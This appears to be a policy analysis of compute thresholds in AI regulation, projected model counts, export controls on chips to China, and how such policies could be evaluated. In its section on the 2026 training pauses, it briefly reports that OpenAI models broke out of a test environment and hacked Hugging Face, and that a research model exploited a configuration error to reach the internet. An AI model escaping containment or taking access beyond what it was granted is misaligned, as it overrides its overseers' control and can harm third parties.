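| Law | Training compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | above 10²⁵ operations | presumption of "high impact capabilities", which puts a model in the systemic-risk class |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including fine-tuning | duties for frontier developers, with more for those above $500 million in yearly revenue |
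| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | above 10²⁶ | duties for frontier developers, with more for those above a revenue threshold |

The wording of the European rule comes from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the text, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September 2026. The California figures are from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the New York definition is from the insurance publisher IRMI. A federal executive order, since revoked, also required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

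New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. A company therefore no longer leaves the large-developer category when training gets cheaper, although the definition of a frontier model still depends on compute.

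Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed limit. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the strictest proposal would also prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ operations.

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. Article 51, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, instructs it to do so in light of technological developments. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, although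 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

Regulators who want a compute threshold to cover only the few largest models have to raise it as compute grows, while those who want it to cover every model above a fixed level of capability have to lower it as algorithms improve. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 is as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2023.

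### Projected numbers of models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many models would exceed a fixed threshold if past trends continued. The first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The median projection is 10 models above that threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030.

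The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year. Its size depends on investment, on the performance of chips for their price, and on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI then assumes that other models' training compute is spread below the maximum much as it was between 2010 and 2024, and draws the expected number of models from that distribution. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Two other scenarios vary investment, the total number of models, and the number that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute:

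| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median investment figure was originally about $300 billion. Epoch AI lowered it after calculating that the projected training runs would together need an implausible amount of electricity.

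These counts cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for instance because they set a record or attract many users. Versions of the same base model count as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are counted once. A regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to supervise.

Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method on older data. Using information up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four high thresholds in 2024, with an average error of 5 models. When it started from 2019 instead, the average error was 8.5. No published count appears to show how accurate the projection itself has been since May 2025. Such a count would be hard to make because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

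Epoch AI acknowledges that the projection also leaves out the effect of regulation on the number of models. If companies ignore the threshold when they design their models, this omission matters little for planning a regulator's staffing. But if they try to avoid the threshold, more models should end up just below it, and the past distribution of compute will no longer predict how many lie above it.

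### When developers use compute differently

A compute threshold is useful for safety only as long as training compute indicates capability. That relation can weaken even if no company tries to avoid the law. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5, released about five months later, used less. Yet GPT-5 held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September, so a regulator ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

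The likely reason is that extra compute had become more valuable in reasoning training than in a larger pretraining run. This fits a broader change described in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in which improvements increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more compute while they produce an answer, although larger pretraining runs still help. The GPT-5 estimate therefore shows that a threshold calibrated on one training method can give misleading results for models trained with another, not that pretraining compute has stopped mattering.

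Regulatory thresholds can still count compute that developers move from pretraining to post-training. The EU rule counts cumulative training compute, and California includes fine-tuning. However, the move changes how much capability a given total represents. Compute moved to inference is left out of the total, and Ansari found no inference-based obligations in the European, American or British thresholds.

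Ansari lists three other ways of staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding an already trained model. Guidelines for the EU AI Act limit some of this by treating a modified model as a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that uses less compute than that to modify a model stays under the limit.

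Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. In GATE's example, running a model 100 times longer is worth 10 times as much training compute, so making up for a 100-fold reduction in training compute would require running the model 10,000 times longer. Few companies could offer this to millions of customers. But a government or criminal group with one valuable task might still pay for it, and safety laws are supposed to prevent such uses.

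*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as an imperfect improvement. GATE's exchange rate would give inference half the weight of training. But a regulator can't calculate the total when training ends, because customers decide later how long to run the model. Once developers can release or sell the model, enforcement requires monitoring its use. Ansari judged that commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 possible monitoring mechanisms, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

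### How long a limit would last

A limit on training compute can also lose its effect because algorithms improve. If a dangerous capability now needs N times the permitted compute, and efficiency grows G-fold a year, developers can reach it within the limit after

ln N / ln G years

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives efficiency growth, which he cites estimates of between 3-fold and 60-fold a year for, as a reason why governments may lose the ability to restrain AI. They would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

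The reply is that algorithms don't improve by themselves. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute produces algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth reduces both inputs to capability. The strength of this effect depends on β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stops growing, the time becomes

(N^β − 1) / (β · ln G) years

where G is now the yearly growth of efficiency just before the freeze. The table shows the time until efficiency has improved 100-fold.

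| Growth of efficiency before the freeze | Growth continues | Research effort frozen, β = 0.25 | Research effort frozen, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.2 years | 7.9 years | 90 years |
| 10-fold a year | 2.0 years | 3.8 years | 43 years |
| 60-fold a year | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 24 years |

Uncertainty about β therefore matters more here than uncertainty about the past rate of progress. Both values could fit the same record of steady growth, but one implies that the limit lasts a few years and the other that it lasts decades. The freeze would also have to include researchers and the AI systems that assist them, which a cap on training compute alone wouldn't do.

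The 60-fold rate describes catching up with an existing capability. It is a poor guide to the effect of a worldwide cap, because nobody could train the first model above the cap for others to learn from. It is more relevant to a national law, since foreign developers could still train larger models for others to imitate.

Barnett's earlier catalogue suggests that research would continue under even a very tight cap, but doesn't estimate how fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreed pause, makes the speed of progress proportional to the square root of research compute. The square root is a calibrated assumption rather than an estimate. Under it, cutting research compute by three quarters would halve the speed of progress, and cutting it by 99 percent would reduce the speed to a tenth.

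That model also shows why limiting the use of chips differs from limiting their number. In it, installed compute doubles every six months. If countries stopped capability research for two years but kept installing chips, they would have 16 times as much compute when the pause ended. If research then used the same share of compute as before, it would restart at four times its earlier speed.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well as compute. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and the number who can advance the frontier is still fairly small. But interviews would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few, so inspectors would then have to find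 and monitor much smaller groups of chips.

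## Learning from export controls and training pauses

Nobody has observed the effect of a cap on training compute. But the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy since 2022, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for weeks. If either event disrupted the steady growth of compute, it could provide information that steady growth can't.

### Comparing developers and comparing dates

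One design, called difference-in-differences, compares developers that a policy affects with developers that it doesn't:

effect = (change among affected developers) − (change among unaffected developers)

Each bracket contains the yearly gain in score after the policy minus the yearly gain before it. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes anything that changed for everyone at once, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Suppose a policy cuts the growth of the affected developers' compute from 4.5-fold to 2-fold a year, while the others continue at 4.5-fold. The affected developers then fall behind the others by 8.1 points a year in model X and 4.0 in model Y. Dividing this loss by 0.35, the fall in the yearly growth of log₁₀ C, gives a value for *a* of 23 in model X and 11.5 in model Y, so such a policy would identify the parameter that separates the two models.

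The comparison works only if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without the policy and the policy does not affect the comparison group. The division also requires that the policy changed scores only by changing compute.

The other design, an event study, follows an outcome week by week around the date of a policy change and measures how far it departs from its level just before. It requires that nothing else relevant happened at the time and that people didn't act on the policy in advance. It suits outcomes that respond quickly, such as programmers' choice of software, which can change within days. It suits frontier model training less well, because a laboratory plans and trains a model over many months, during which other things change too.

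### Four years of chip controls

The American controls consist of many steps, some of which never took full effect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of the first three steps in the table. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the fourth, which was short-lived, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers the last.

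| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider controls on AI chips |
| 2 December 2024 | Further tightening, including of chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion framework, with worldwide licensing; the government dropped it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmation that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences |
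| 19 November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and for exports to several more countries |

Even the dates of the controls can be unclear. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months before the May confirmation, though American officials disputed that there had been a gap. The controls have also loosened at times. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official overseeing the export control agency pressed staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips faster.

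### Estimates for companies and programmers

No published study appears to estimate how much the controls reduced Chinese training compute or the capability of Chinese models. The closest estimates are of effects on company accounts and programmers' behaviour.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence for almost any American technology. The government added more than 1,300 Chinese firms in different years from 2013 onward, so the researchers could compare the accounts of listed and unlisted firms before and after each listing. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency.

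These are large effects, but the firms come from many industries and revenue is a poor measure of AI capability. The comparison between listed and unlisted firms also has weaknesses that would affect a study of AI companies. Albertson and colleagues cite evidence that American suppliers stop selling to all Chinese customers after the government lists one of them. This hurts the unlisted firms too, so the estimated effect is too small. If a listed firm moves its business to a new company that the data don't link to it, the estimate is too large.

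A study of a 2007 American export rule found that affected Chinese importers raised their research spending by roughly half. A structural model of a chip restriction would therefore have to let research effort respond to the restriction. If it cut compute but kept everything else on its previous trend, it would overstate the loss.

Jin and colleagues looked for such a response in AI. They counted how often programmers copied software projects on the website GitHub in the weeks around the first three control dates and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 a week per project among Chinese users and by 0.012 among American users. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards open AI models, which a foreign government can't withdraw.

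The evidence is weak, partly because Jin and colleagues inferred each user's country from the time of day. They assigned activity in the hours up to 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, the Chinese group includes activity from the European working day and the American morning. Other events also happened close to the dates of the controls. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's new controls, and the model would have attracted programmers even without them.

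They also found that Chinese papers on doing more with less compute, for example by compressing models, increased relative to American ones after the 2022 controls. But they compared the number of papers rather than their share of all AI papers. Chinese AI research was growing quickly, so the number of papers on efficiency could have risen without any change of emphasis. Their data begin in 2022, which leaves little time before the controls to check whether the two countries were already diverging.

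### How far Chinese and open models trail

Public debate relies more on the gap between the best models and those behind them. Many of the models behind are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also measured it.

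| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Best Chinese and best American models on the ECI since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models from January to September 2025 on hacking tasks (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
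| DeepSeek V4-Pro on tests in five fields (CAISI) | about 8 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because of the methods used. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of random resamples of the benchmark data. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher increases the gap from four months to six. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks that developers can't prepare for.

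How far a model appears to lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, but did worse than a model released seven months earlier in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the gap between open and closed models also isn't the same as the gap between American and Chinese ones. Even with a perfect measurement of the gap between the two countries, an analyst estimating the effect of the controls would have to subtract the gap that would exist without them, which nobody can observe.

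### A dose that nobody has measured

Estimating the effect of a restriction requires knowing how much it restricted companies in practice. Companies with chips in stock can keep training after a ban, so its effects may appear only as the stock ages or runs out. Others obtain banned chips illegally. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the November 2026 rule is meant to restrict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries or prevent access through the cloud.

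Public data don't fill this gap. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's estimated computing performance, and Chinese owners may have become more secretive because of the controls. An analyst therefore can't calculate *a* from a loss in score.

Published training compute offers a partial substitute. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in December 2024 and scored 133. Less than a year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scored 146. Training compute grew by only 27 percent, which is close to a freeze, but the score rose by 13 points. Model X predicts a gain of 2.4 points from this increase in compute, and model Y predicts about 8.

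That is strong evidence against model X for this company, but it doesn't measure what a cap would do. The second model was a reasoning model and the first wasn't, so the gain includes a one-time change of method. DeepSeek's compute for experiments may also have grown, and the company could learn from rivals that kept expanding. It is also unclear from the record whether DeepSeek kept its runs small because of the controls.

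Chip scarcity may have encouraged efficiency. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained a large model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the controls still permitted at the time. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that such pressure can make the controls backfire. Feith, an advocate of the controls, counters that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027, in significant part because of the controls. Both could be right, since better methods may have made up for some of the lost hardware. Comparisons of models reflect such adaptation, which comparisons of chips miss because they measure only one input.

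### When followers learn from leaders

Difference-in-differences also fails if the unaffected group's progress helps the affected group. Chinese developers can read American research and train on the outputs of American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American models. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond.

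A small model shows how much imitation can hide. Let G be the gap in ECI points, m the points a year that followers gain through their own research and compute, and θ the share of the gap that they close each year by learning from the leaders:

followers' yearly gain = m + θ · G

If the leaders gain 14 points a year, the gap settles where the followers gain 14 as well, which gives

G = (14 − m) / θ

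If m is 7 and θ is 1, the gap is 7 points, or six months. If export controls then reduce m to 5, the gap widens to 9 points, or just under eight months, and stays there. Both groups again gain 14 points a year, so a later comparison of growth rates would show no effect, even though the controls had cut the followers' own progress by more than a quarter. The gap widens by nearly two months, but published measurements of it differ by more than that.

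A worldwide cap would slow the leaders too, so we can't predict its effect from the small effect of a national restriction.

### Controls that respond to capability

Governments also don't time their policies at random. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, American officials had been following evidence that larger training runs produce more capable models, and this partly led to the October 2022 controls. The controls were therefore a response to expected capability as well as a possible influence on later capability.

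The resulting bias can go in either direction. Suppose Chinese models usually gain 14 points a year, and the government tightens its controls after a year in which they gain 18. If those 18 points were a lucky result, the next year's gain will probably be close to 14 whatever the government does, and the controls will seem to have reduced it by about 4 points in a before-and-after comparison. But if the 18 points marked the start of a faster trend that would have reached 20 the next year, controls that reduce the gain to 18 will seem to have done nothing.

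Changes to export controls made for reasons unrelated to Chinese progress would be more informative. If some companies received their H200 chips months before others only because of delays in processing licences, an analyst could compare the two groups' later models. The analyst would need each company's application, approval and delivery dates, and evidence that officials hadn't put the most promising laboratories first or last.

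### The training pauses of 2026

Pauses at AI companies may avoid the problem of the unknown dose, because a company knows exactly what it stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued throughout, along with other research and product work.

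OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

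Pauses this short hardly show up in public scores. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, a complete halt to progress for two weeks would reduce the gain by about half a point, and a partial halt would reduce it by less. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5's score is much wider than that, running from 155 to 166.

A short training pause would also be hard to detect from release dates. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at intervals of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days. These intervals have a standard deviation of about 32 days, so an analyst would need around 20 releases, each delayed by two weeks, to detect the delay reliably. A company can also make up lost time by shortening a later stage of development, or hold back a finished model for commercial reasons.

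The reasons for the pauses complicate any comparison further. Besides the hacking incident, OpenAI cited evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, so it paused when capability was rising quickly. Its new monitoring also continued after the pause, and OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. If that overhead applied to all of its compute, it would offset seven weeks of growth at 4-fold a year, more than the two-week pause itself. Other companies make a poor comparison group because Anthropic paused some work in the same period, and the rest could react to their rivals' difficulties.

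### What a laboratory's records could show

Inside OpenAI, however, the pause reduced some teams' compute while their staff stayed the same, which is close to the experiment that researchers have asked laboratories to run. OpenAI says it examined each workload separately, so some resumed quickly and others had to wait. If the company kept daily records of each team's compute, an analyst could compare teams that regained it early with those that regained it late.

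The outcome would have to change within weeks. One candidate is the compute a team needs to train a small test model to a fixed level of accuracy, measured at regular intervals before, during and after the pause. If the teams without compute kept improving at almost the same rate, experiments would seem to be less of a bottleneck than in Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier experiments.

Two things would still limit the result. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved workloads to the new environments, so the early and late teams did different kinds of research. A short pause also probably understates how much a long one would slow research, because researchers who lose their chips for two weeks can analyse old results or write code for the next experiment, but they would run out of such work in a year-long pause.

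### Planning a policy that can be evaluated

Governments could make future policies easier to evaluate by introducing them in stages. If a licensing rule applied to some groups of developers or data centres six months before others, the later groups would serve as a comparison until the rule applied to them. The order should be random, or at least not depend on any group's recent progress. The drawback for security policy is that a group that is still exempt can resell computing power to one that isn't.

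Evaluators should record both when people learn of a policy and when it takes effect. Developers who know about a chip restriction in advance will stockpile, so their purchases just before it starts are part of its effect and make a bad baseline. A surprise restriction avoids this problem but shows only how developers react to surprises, which may be a poor guide to how they behave under a lasting rule.

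The November 2026 rule has some of these features by accident. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the government filed the rule three days before it took effect, and that the industry had expected only some of its changes. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence, and systems for recommending products or posts are exempt. An analyst could compare rentals just above and below the limit, or rentals for AI training with rentals for exempt uses.

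Evasion could distort both comparisons, since customers can split a large rental into smaller ones or mislabel its purpose. Some adjustment also began early. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia had told data centre operators earlier that month to get at least 51 percent of their business from customers outside China.

Learning from these policies depends most on good records, which must be collected at the time. They would cover each developer's training compute, experimental compute and staff, as well as scores on a private set of tests taken on fixed dates, whether or not a model is ready for release. If quarterly scores scatter by about 2 points, the difference between two groups' slopes after the policy begins has a standard error of about 5 points a year after one year of data and 1.7 after two. The predictions of models X and Y differ by about 4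 points a year for a policy that slows compute growth to 2-fold, so one year of data couldn't separate them, but two years probably could. This assumes regulators already know each group's earlier trend well, so they would need to start testing a year or two before the policy begins.
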